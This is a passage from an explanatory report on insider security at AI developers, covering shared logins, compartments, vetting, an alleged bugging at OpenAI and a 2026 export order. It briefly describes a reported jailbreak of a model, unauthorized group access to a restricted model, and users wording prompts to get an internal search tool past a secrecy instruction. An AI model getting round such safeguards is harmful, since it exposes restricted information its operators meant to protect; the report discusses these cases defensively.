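Another objection to personal accounts is that twelve of them give attackers twelve logins to steal, and the firm may forget to close some. The worry about theft is not very persuasive, because a shared password is already stored on twelve laptops. Forgotten accounts are a real problem, because a personal account left open is as useful to a former employee as an old shared password. Somebody therefore has to track departures.

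### What CERT found about sabotage

The 2005 *Insider Threat Study*, published by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of insider sabotage between 1996 and 2002. In 59 percent of the cases, the saboteur was a former employee or contractor, and only 43 percent of the saboteurs still had authorized access when they attacked. Most of the saboteurs broke into other accounts, created hidden ones, or used shared ones.

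That last finding combines three methods, so it does not show how much damage shared accounts alone made possible. The sample was also limited to cases in which someone had discovered the sabotage and identified the saboteur. Any case in which a shared login hid the culprit would be missing from the 49, so the study may well understate the problem.

*The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage*, a 2008 paper by CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, describes a common sequence. An unhappy employee, often a system administrator, sets up or learns of a route into the system that managers do not know about. When the employee loses the job, the company closes their named account but misses the other route, and the former employee uses it to attack. A shared password that nobody has changed gives a former employee such a route without any preparation.

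These cases predate cloud computing and the common use of hardware keys, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI developers today. The same sequence could still happen at any company that finds the accounts it needs to close by searching for a person's name.

### Emergency accounts, service accounts and a rule for sharing

Some accounts can't belong to one person. If the system that checks everyone's hardware keys crashes, the engineers who could repair it can't log in, because logging in requires that system. Companies therefore keep an emergency account that works without it. They can lock the password in a safe and record who takes it out, so that they can tell who used the account. They can also have every use set off an alarm and change the password afterwards.

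Service accounts belong to programs, such as a nightly backup or a job that moves training data. A program cannot touch a hardware key, so it usually proves its identity with a stored secret. An engineer who can read the secret can act as the program, and the log will show only the program's name. The usual precautions are to make one person responsible for the account, limit it to its task, and stop people from logging in with it. (AI agents, which choose many of their own actions, need separate arrangements.)

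NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, does not ban shared accounts but has a rule that people must authenticate individually before using one. The invented testing firm could follow this rule by putting a gateway in front of its shared account, eval-team. Dolan would log in to the gateway with his own key, and the gateway would connect him to the account without showing him its password. The gateway's log would show that Dolan was connected from 02:31 to 04:45.

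This solves most of the problems with sharing. The firm can remove Dolan by closing his gateway account, and the other eleven can keep working. NIST also tells organizations to change a shared account's credentials when someone leaves the group, which shuts out anyone who learned the password another way. But the developer's log still shows only eval-team, so an investigator has to match it with the gateway's log by time. If three testers were connected at 02:40, the investigator can tell them apart only if the gateway recorded which requests came through which connection. The eval-team account also still has every permission that any of the twelve needs.

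### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues covers people like the invented testers, who work for outside organizations and need access to a developer's unreleased models. RUSI produced it with Google's support, after three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts. The rows of its main product, the Access–Risk Matrix, list eight kinds of access, from asking a model questions to reaching the machines it runs on. The columns list eight risks, including model theft, removal of safety controls, and use of the model to cause harm.

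Most combinations of access and risk in the table have a rating. High means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but is not the primary mechanism, and low means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. A developer considering an evaluator's request finds the row for the requested access, sees which risks are rated highest, and chooses controls for those.

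Two of the columns concern logins. Credential compromise is when an adversary obtains an outsider's credentials, and access persistence is when someone exploits access that remains active after the authorized period.

| Kind of access | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High |
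| Configuration | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not rated |
| Tools and external connections | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | High | High |

The matrix has at least one inconsistency. Hurel and colleagues do not rate credential compromise for tools and external connections, but they list it elsewhere in the report as a risk of that access, which can include authentication tokens. They describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision.

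The Mythos incident is a reasonable test of the matrix because the workshops took place before it. The matrix covers outside evaluators of closed models, and the contractor may not have been one. SiliconANGLE describes it as an evaluator, while CBS News refers more broadly to vendors that help develop models. The login problem would be much the same in either case.

The first row applies because the group reportedly asked the model questions, and nobody has alleged that it reached the weights. Under credential compromise, that row lists evaluators' credentials that have leaked or been "shared inadequately", which closely matches the reports. Under access persistence, it lists continued access beyond the approved scope, which fits if the contractor's worker had no permission to use Mythos. But the access was probably not left over from an old job, since The Next Web describes the worker as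 currently employed.

The medium ratings are harder to defend as a guide to how much protection the model needed. They measure how much a kind of access contributes to a threat, regardless of what the model can do, so asking Mythos questions gets the same ratings as asking an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do by asking it questions, so even the lightest kind of access was enough to cause the harm the company feared. A developer using the matrix would also have to assess the model's capabilities.

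Against stolen or shared credentials, Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware keys, least privilege, monitoring for unusual activity, and a security assessment of the outside organization before it gets access. Least privilege would probably have helped the most, for the reason already given. A hardware key would have made it harder for the others to log in by themselves, but would not have helped if, as Security Boulevard claims, the group had an API key. Monitoring might have caught several people using one worker's account.

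Their controls for persistent access include credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for departing staff. These would have done little to stop a current worker from letting the group in on the first day, as reportedly happened, but expiring credentials could have shortened the episode. If the vendor's credentials had lasted 24 hours and each renewal had required the worker's own hardware key, the group would have needed the worker's help about fourteen times between 7 and 21 April.

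## The recording device at OpenAI and how much its staff could see

Hardware keys and expiring credentials protect logins, but they don't stop someone from learning a company's plans by listening to its meetings. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He denies the charge, and a jury has not yet heard the evidence.

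### The prosecution's allegations

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company concluded the recorder had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in its meetings.

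OpenAI described the device as sophisticated. The hardware was a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. Any sophistication was in the software, which OpenAI said used advanced encryption. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, notes that the FBI's affidavit says only that the contents "may have been" encrypted, and OpenAI could not recover any files from the memory card.

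Prosecutors also cite two sets of questions to AI tools. About six weeks earlier, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* adds that he asked about calendars and where senior executives were. Then, between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder, encrypt its memory card and listen remotely. Prosecutors attribute these prompts to Alfozan and have not charged his wife.

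### Records inside and outside the company

OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was installed, so there is no footage of the installation. Other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on the 28th. This shows that he had the opportunity to install it, but he could have been there for other reasons. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but that rule didn't physically stop anyone else from entering. A badge reader could have kept Alfozan out, or at least recorded whose badge opened the door.

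After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. Gioino reports that it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. He also left a bag in a printer room that day, and security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board in it. The camera's footage is much better evidence than the corridor footage, because someone unaware of a hidden recorder has little reason to look behind a television. But OpenAI got it only because staff had already found the device. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, attributes that discovery to a routine check.

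The internal queries were linked to Alfozan by name. Before 30 September, though, they would have been weak grounds for suspicion, since anyone organizing a meeting might ask for a room that holds six. Some of his other alleged questions were more unusual for an engineer. Antena 3 reports that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he allegedly asked for internal context on the meeting, such as Slack messages. This too could have an innocent explanation, because he hosted a round table that month that the Saudi communications minister attended. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about Alfozan's prompts before staff found the device, but the company had not replied by publication.

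The most detailed evidence was in the chatbot account of Alfozan's wife, which was not part of the records OpenAI kept as his employer. Some of the prompts contained the device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware, so whoever wrote them almost certainly had the device. The account shared identifiers and internet addresses with Alfozan's own chatbot account, but the accounts of two people in one home often would. Investigators therefore need other evidence to decide which person in the household was typing.

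Most employers could not search a relative's chatbot account. OpenAI may be an exception because it runs ChatGPT, although Gioino wrote that it was still unknown which company ran the chatbot. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), OpenAI credits its own models with helping it trace the device to a specific employee, but its statement did not specify which records the models had searched. If those records included ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's customers would have good reason to ask when it uses their conversations as evidence.

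### The case since October

Alfozan was indicted on 27 October for intercepting oral communications and pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria, who also tried Linwei Ding, set the trial for 20 January 2027. The maximum sentence is five years.

The charge does not include espionage or theft of trade secrets. In November, prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence of either, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But within about a week, they said in a filing of 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports.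 Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September, many about what prosecutors called possible trade secrets. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, made AI transcripts of some, and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of a partnership document marked "confidential".

Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer. One of them asked the public not to draw conclusions from his nationality. Nationality was already a contentious subject at AI companies.

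A recorder left in a room for two days can capture at most 48 hours of sound, but Antena 3 reports that prosecutors claim more than 160 hours, from dozens of meetings over three weeks. If the November filing is accurate, most of that material must have come from an earlier installation or another device. OpenAI may therefore have found this recorder within two days, but only after missing weeks of recording.

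On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and remarked that there was no "spy story" before him. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the next day to have him returned to custody, and that a hearing was due on 3 December.

In October, OpenAI said it had no indications of Alfozan "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". The later allegations don't contradict this, because recorded conversations and a photographed business document fall outside all three categories. The statement also covers only inappropriate access, and if a company lets its engineers read most of its code, reading it isn't inappropriate and will look normal in the logs.

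### Least privilege and compartments

Least privilege is hard to apply file by file in a large company, but compartments make it manageable. The company divides its work into projects, lists the people who work on each, and gives no one else access. Even a senior engineer with an excellent record can't open a project's files without a reason to be on its list.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 engineers and 40 projects, and each engineer has a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal. If everyone can read everything, the chance that at least one thief can read a particular project is about 86 percent. If each engineer can read only the two projects they work on, an average project has 100 members, and the chance falls to just under 10 percent. The company is still as likely to employ a thief, but the thief can reach two projects instead of 40. After a leak, investigators can start with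 100 names instead of 2,000.

Compartments also make the audit log more informative. When everyone can read every team's training code, a thief reading it looks like a curious colleague. When access is limited by team, the system refuses the request and records the attempt, so someone can ask about it.

The calculation assumes that thieves end up on projects at random. A foreign intelligence service would presumably try to recruit someone who already works on the project it wants, so the benefit is smaller than calculated. A compartment also has to cover every place where the project's information is kept, including chat channels, calendars and meeting rooms. The executive conference room was supposed to be a compartment of this kind.

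### Two accounts of OpenAI's compartments

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun strictly limiting which staff could access which projects. OpenAI called this "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the Financial Times account relied on several unnamed people close to the company. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff who had been formally "read in" to a project could access or discuss it. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in shared office space.

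A Reuters investigation from November 2026, which NDTV carried, is hard to reconcile with that description. Five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work, because the company kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. In the past, OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees feared that a determined person could find crucial information there.

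OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions showed its security program identifying and responding to risks.

Both accounts may be partly right. A team can keep its design documents private and avoid discussing its work in the cafeteria while the code for its experiments sits in the monorepo, where an engineer from another team can work out the method. Some of the complaints predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's controls today. But OpenAI's reply covers only "much of" its most sensitive work, so it is unclear how much of the rest an ordinary engineer can read.

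Wide access for staff also helps outsiders who take over a staff account. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

A monorepo is useful because an engineer who changes a shared function can find every program that uses it and correct them all at once. If the code were split among 40 closed repositories, she would have to ask 40 teams. A reasonable compromise is to share general tools and close off the parts that contain research findings, such as the training recipe for an unreleased model. OpenAI's reply suggests an arrangement like this. This arrangement works only if researchers consistently put new findings in the closed part, and they can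 easily forget to do so when an experiment starts as a small change to a shared tool.

### Slower research and hidden mistakes

City AM reports that tenting frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policy complained to the Financial Times, as quoted by Maginative. Compartments this coarse are especially wasteful when someone needs a single result from another project, because they must join the whole project or do without the result. OpenAI has since refined the approach.

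Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition keeps AI leaders from slowing down to improve security. OpenAI now seems willing to slow down somewhat. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

Compartments also hide mistakes. Suppose one team discovers that a data-cleaning tool deletes every sentence containing an accented letter, and fixes only its own copy. A second team, in another compartment, uses the same tool and spends three weeks trying to find out why its model is bad at French. In an open repository, the second team could have found the fix with a search.

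A flaw in a safety test is also more likely to be caught if more people read the test. If each reader has a 2 percent chance of noticing the flaw, 100 readers will catch it about 87 percent of the time, while 10 readers will catch it only 18 percent of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because most people who are allowed to open a file never do. Having few readers also helps a saboteur, since an engineer who weakens a safety test inside a ten-person project has only nine colleagues who might notice.

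A company can reduce this drawback by temporarily letting a few reviewers from other teams into each compartment. Those reviewers see more than anyone else on the technical staff, so they are attractive targets for recruitment and need closer vetting.

### Search tools that answer from restricted files

An internal AI search tool can expose compartmented information to employees who lack access to it, without anyone changing a permission. Such a tool typically splits the company's documents, code and chat messages into passages and stores them in an index. When an employee asks a question, the tool retrieves the best-matching passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Building the index requires reading nearly everything, so the tool runs under a service account with very wide permissions. If it also answers questions with those permissions, every employee can use it to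 get information from files they are not allowed to open.

Joan Petrie, the invented researcher, does not work on a restricted project called Heron and can't open its files. She asks the search tool why last month's big training run failed. The tool finds Heron's report and summarizes it for her, including the new training method that caused the failure. The report's access log shows only that the service account read it. Unless the tool keeps its own record of who asked what and which passages it used, nobody can tell that Petrie learned about the method.

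To prevent this, the tool has to apply Petrie's permissions when it searches for an answer to her question. It can store a list of permitted readers with each passage and search only the passages she could open. This check must happen before the language model receives any text. Giving the model everything and telling it to keep Heron secret is much less reliable, because a persistent user may find wording that gets around the instruction.

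Copied permissions also go out of date. If the tool updates its lists every night, someone who leaves Heron at nine in the morning can still search the project's files for the rest of the day. The tool can avoid this by checking the original system before it uses each passage, but this slows its answers. Even a refusal can leak information. If the tool replies "Three documents about Heron are restricted," Petrie learns that the project exists. And if a Heron engineer pastes a summary into an open chat channel, the tool will index that text as open to everyone.

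A tool that makes files easier to find makes loose permissions more dangerous, even if it applies those permissions perfectly. Reuters' sources thought the monorepo's complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search through that much material. Many companies also have old documents that are open to all staff only because nobody restricted them, and until recently these were hard to find.

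Alfozan allegedly asked the tool about rooms and calendars, which companies often let all staff look up. The reported allegations do not include a claim that it showed him anything he couldn't have opened himself, but it could still have saved him hours of looking through calendars. Before switching on such a tool, a company can log in as a newly hired engineer, ask about its most sensitive projects and its executives' movements, and restrict access to any sensitive information the answers reveal.

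## The June 2026 export order and the vetting of researchers

Compartments limit what each employee can reach, but a company still has to choose whom to admit to them. In June 2026 the US government limited that choice for Anthropic by requiring it to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models.

### From 12 to 30 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and that fewer customers had access to it.

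Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It said the jailbreak had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

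*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon and reports that Amazon's chief executive passed it to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, would not confirm this to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. In both accounts, the concern was what users might do with Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access without anyone publicly accusing them of misconduct.

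Anthropic could not sort its customers by citizenship at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Personal accounts would not have solved this problem, because a company can know who is using an account without knowing that person's citizenship, and an internet address does not reveal it either.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Four days later, he lifted the requirement for both models, and Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored access worldwide. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted it after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

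The government could issue a similar order again. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

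### How showing someone a file becomes an export

Lutnick's order applied to people in San Francisco because of an old rule on "deemed exports." Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of nationality.

Suppose Joan Petrie, the invented researcher, is a Canadian who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If a colleague shows her the design of a controlled chip, the company has exported the design to Canada, even though neither she nor the document has left the building. The company needs a license to show her the design if it would need one to send the design to Toronto.

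The regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents of the United States, refugees, and people granted asylum. Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI, is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The deemed-export rule would therefore have treated him like an American.

Mayer Brown considers the June order new partly because Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive answers but no part of the model. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks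 that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

Giving foreign employees access to a model can create export problems even if the law doesn't control the model itself. Some of Petrie's tests check whether a model gives real help with a dangerous virus. If it does, its answer may be controlled information, in which case the company would have exported it by letting her run the test. Just Security therefore recommends that AI developers log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. In other industries, a log of opened files is usually enough, because the controlled information exists before anyone asks for it.

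Makers of chips and aircraft have managed deemed exports for decades with technology control plans. These written procedures set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions, and cover physical and computer security, staff screening and training. If an employee needs a license, the company applies for that person and keeps them away from the controlled work until the government decides. For Petrie, this might mean waiting to run the virus test while she carries on with the rest of her job.

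### Washington's offer of help

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies may decline, and the memorandum does not specify which employees the government would check or what it would tell their employers.

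The two actions reflect a disagreement inside the administration. Just Security cites a report by The Information that some officials had earlier proposed barring foreign employees of US developers from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the proposal out of an executive order on AI that Trump issued on 2 June.

The 120 days ended in early October, and no vetting program under the memorandum appears to have become public since. Later that week, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to find out how AI companies control employee access and which assets they consider most sensitive. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that his letter announced no law or binding requirement. Banks cited Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, although the judge had overturned that part of the verdict in August. In November, the Senate's Democratic leader,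 Chuck Schumer, asked for intelligence briefings on alleged Chinese efforts to get information from US AI companies, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*.

The companies have been hiring people who used to do this work for the government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These hires have experience of how foreign services recruit, but they lost access to classified files when they left government.

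### What a background check covers

Suppose Petrie applies for a job in California that would give her access to unreleased models. The company first checks her identity. It compares her face with her passport, preferably in person, and asks her university whether she earned her degree, using contact details it looked up itself. In the filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more such attempts.

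The company then calls her previous employers. Many US employers confirm only job titles and dates, partly because they fear lawsuits, so the calls can expose an invented job but are unlikely to reveal that she once took files home.

California employers generally must make a conditional offer before asking about convictions, and must then consider whether a conviction matters for the job. They usually pay a screening firm to search court records. Government investigators can also search the FBI's criminal records, which most private employers can't use unless a law authorizes it.

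Debt can give an employee a reason to sell secrets, so the company may want to see Petrie's credit report. California allows employers to use credit reports only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. Federal law requires her written consent, and the company must give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of what it contains. The report would show missed loan payments, but not a payment from a foreign company into an overseas bank account.

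Foreign ties are the hardest part to check. The company can ask Petrie about travel, business interests abroad and contact with foreign officials. It should put the same questions to everyone who applies for the same access, since asking only foreign-born applicants risks a discrimination claim. But if Petrie lies, the company has few ways to find out. A government can compare her answers with border records and with what its intelligence agencies know about foreign spies and their recruits.

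A California law makes it harder to use outside investigators for these checks. A company that hires one must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get her written permission, and let her request a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, said this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He argued that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy would learn a lot from one, but an innocent applicant needs to see the report if the investigator has confused her with someone with the same name.

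Next, the company asks about conflicts of interest, such as a second job, shares in a competitor or a startup of her own. Public company registers can confirm some of the answers. Conflicts can also arise after hiring, as Ding's did, so a company can have staff renew their declarations every year and vet them again whenever they ask for more sensitive access. The US government goes further for employees with security clearances, automatically searching criminal, financial and other records between full reviews.

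Government agencies can also require lie-detector tests, which federal law forbids most private employers from using on applicants. Those employers are probably not losing much, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two such tests while spying for Moscow.

The government has the smallest advantage in vetting some of the applicants who worry officials most. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold security clearances, so the ordinary clearance system does not cover foreign researchers. American investigators also can't easily interview an applicant's former neighbors in Shanghai. The government's help under Trump's memorandum would be most valuable when an intelligence agency already had information about the applicant.

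Vetting also needs to be fast, because a good researcher may accept another offer while waiting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the agency responsible for most US clearances uses AI for many small decisions and then passes the results to a person. The claim about speed comes from the agency itself, and faster checks are not necessarily more accurate.

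### How much vetting can catch

Vetting has to find very few guilty people among many innocent ones. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom intend to steal. A good check flags 80 percent of those five and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, which comes to four would-be thieves and about 250 honest people. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, more than 98 percent of the people it dismissed would be innocent.

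The check is much more useful for a small group. If only 50 people can move the weights of an unreleased model, a check with the same error rate wrongly flags two or three of them, and the company can investigate each case carefully. It can also give the person other work in the meantime, which is much less harmful than firing them.

These figures assume that the thieves already intend to steal when the company checks them. If three of the five decide to steal only after they join, a check at hiring can find at most two, and with the same error rate it will find 1.6 on average.

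The most useful public evidence on this point comes from espionage against the US government. *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 report by Katherine Herbig for the Defense Department's personnel security research center (PERSEREC), examined 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. It found that about two-thirds of those who began spying after 1990 had volunteered. This suggests that most were not agents sent by a foreign service to get a job. It does not establish when they decided to spy, because someone could take a job intending to volunteer later.

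Some spies turned after they were hired, and others had already agreed to spy. Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets in 1985. Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three years before he first approached Soviet intelligence. Ana Montes had agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed its vetting and spied for sixteen years. A better check at hiring might have stopped Montes, but not Ames or Hanssen.

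Herbig's sample includes only people whom investigators identified, and most of them took government secrets, so her percentages may not apply to AI companies. Still, her study is a good reason to spend money on repeated checks, even if that leaves less for the initial check.

Security companies draw the same conclusion, though some of them profit from it. Aviv Nahum, whose startup sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them misses threats that develop later. The article, which Mint carried, also describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a friendly parent at a playground asks an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. No background check on the employee would reveal that approach, so the company depends on the employee to recognize and report it.

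### Excluding people by nationality

The best argument for excluding Chinese citizens is that the Chinese state could coerce even loyal employees. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher in California may have parents in China whom officials can threaten. Vetting can find debts, lies and a criminal record, but it can't predict how an honest person will respond to a threat against their family. On this view, if a stolen model could be used in war, a government should not have to wait until it can identify which employees will give in.

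Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee rely on that law in their campaign to restrict Chinese citizens' access to US national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) cites Energy Department data showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, which the senators call "systemic exposure". The figure measures opportunities for theft, not how many visitors stole anything. According to the Wall Street Journal, some Trump administration officials have made a similar argument about Chinese employees of AI companies.

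Excluding Chinese citizens would still leave many of the thieves in place. Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers, 400 of them Chinese citizens, and that one in 400 of the Chinese citizens would steal, five times the rate of one in 2,000 among the others. The developer should then expect 1.8 thieves. Excluding all 400 Chinese citizens would reduce that to 0.8, but would also remove about 399 honest researchers. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because China's intelligence services could recruit people with other passports.

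Herbig's findings partly support concern about foreign ties. Spies who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign attachments. But a rule based on current citizenship would not exclude naturalized citizens.

The June order was even less precise because it covered citizens of every foreign country. British researchers lost access along with Chinese ones, while an American with large debts and a secret job at a competitor could have kept it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that allies who see how easily Washington can cut them off will work harder to build their own models. Some countries may turn to freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese.

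Discrimination law also limits what a company can do on its own initiative. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. An immigration law also protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. People on temporary visas lack that second protection, so an employer may generally refuse to sponsor any visas. But an employer that sponsors Indian engineers and rejects equally qualified Chinese ones is likely to face a national-origin claim.

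Both laws make exceptions for certain government-imposed restrictions, so an export order can permit what would otherwise be unlawful discrimination. A company that goes further than the order requires loses that protection. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that the company's export checks had discriminated against noncitizens, partly by demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

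Excluding foreigners would also deprive American developers of many of their best researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An order like the one in June would affect a smaller share, because many of these people have become citizens or permanent residents, and some are Americans who studied abroad. But even a fifth of a research team would be hard to replace, and people who feel unwelcome may leave before any rule applies to them.

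Some excluded researchers would take valuable knowledge to a competitor. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a scientist denied a federal research grant over foreign affiliations still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a communist. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile program.

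### Judging individuals

Just Security proposes examining each person's contacts and conduct, with closer scrutiny for those who could do more harm. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists of restricted people. Staff who question unreleased models or run tests for weapons-related abilities would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuous vetting, as holders of government clearances do.

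This avoids much of the waste of excluding people by citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works on the company's payroll software would need no special review, while an American with access to the weights would get a thorough one. It also gives the company a reason for each decision that it can defend in court, which suspicion based on citizenship would not.

The proposed review borrows from US rules on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from controlled data. Employers instead look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. A researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, and so does almost anyone who grew up in China. A company that treats such calls as a warning sign is in practice excluding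 people by origin, and may exclude US citizens too. To judge individuals fairly, it needs to ask who the contacts are and what they want.

Individual vetting can't override the law either. Just Security notes that some export licenses have exceptions for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, and the arms-export rules set a policy of refusing them. It proposes keeping some employees away from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers and letting them use the models for other work. A Chinese virologist hired to run those tests would still effectively lose the job.

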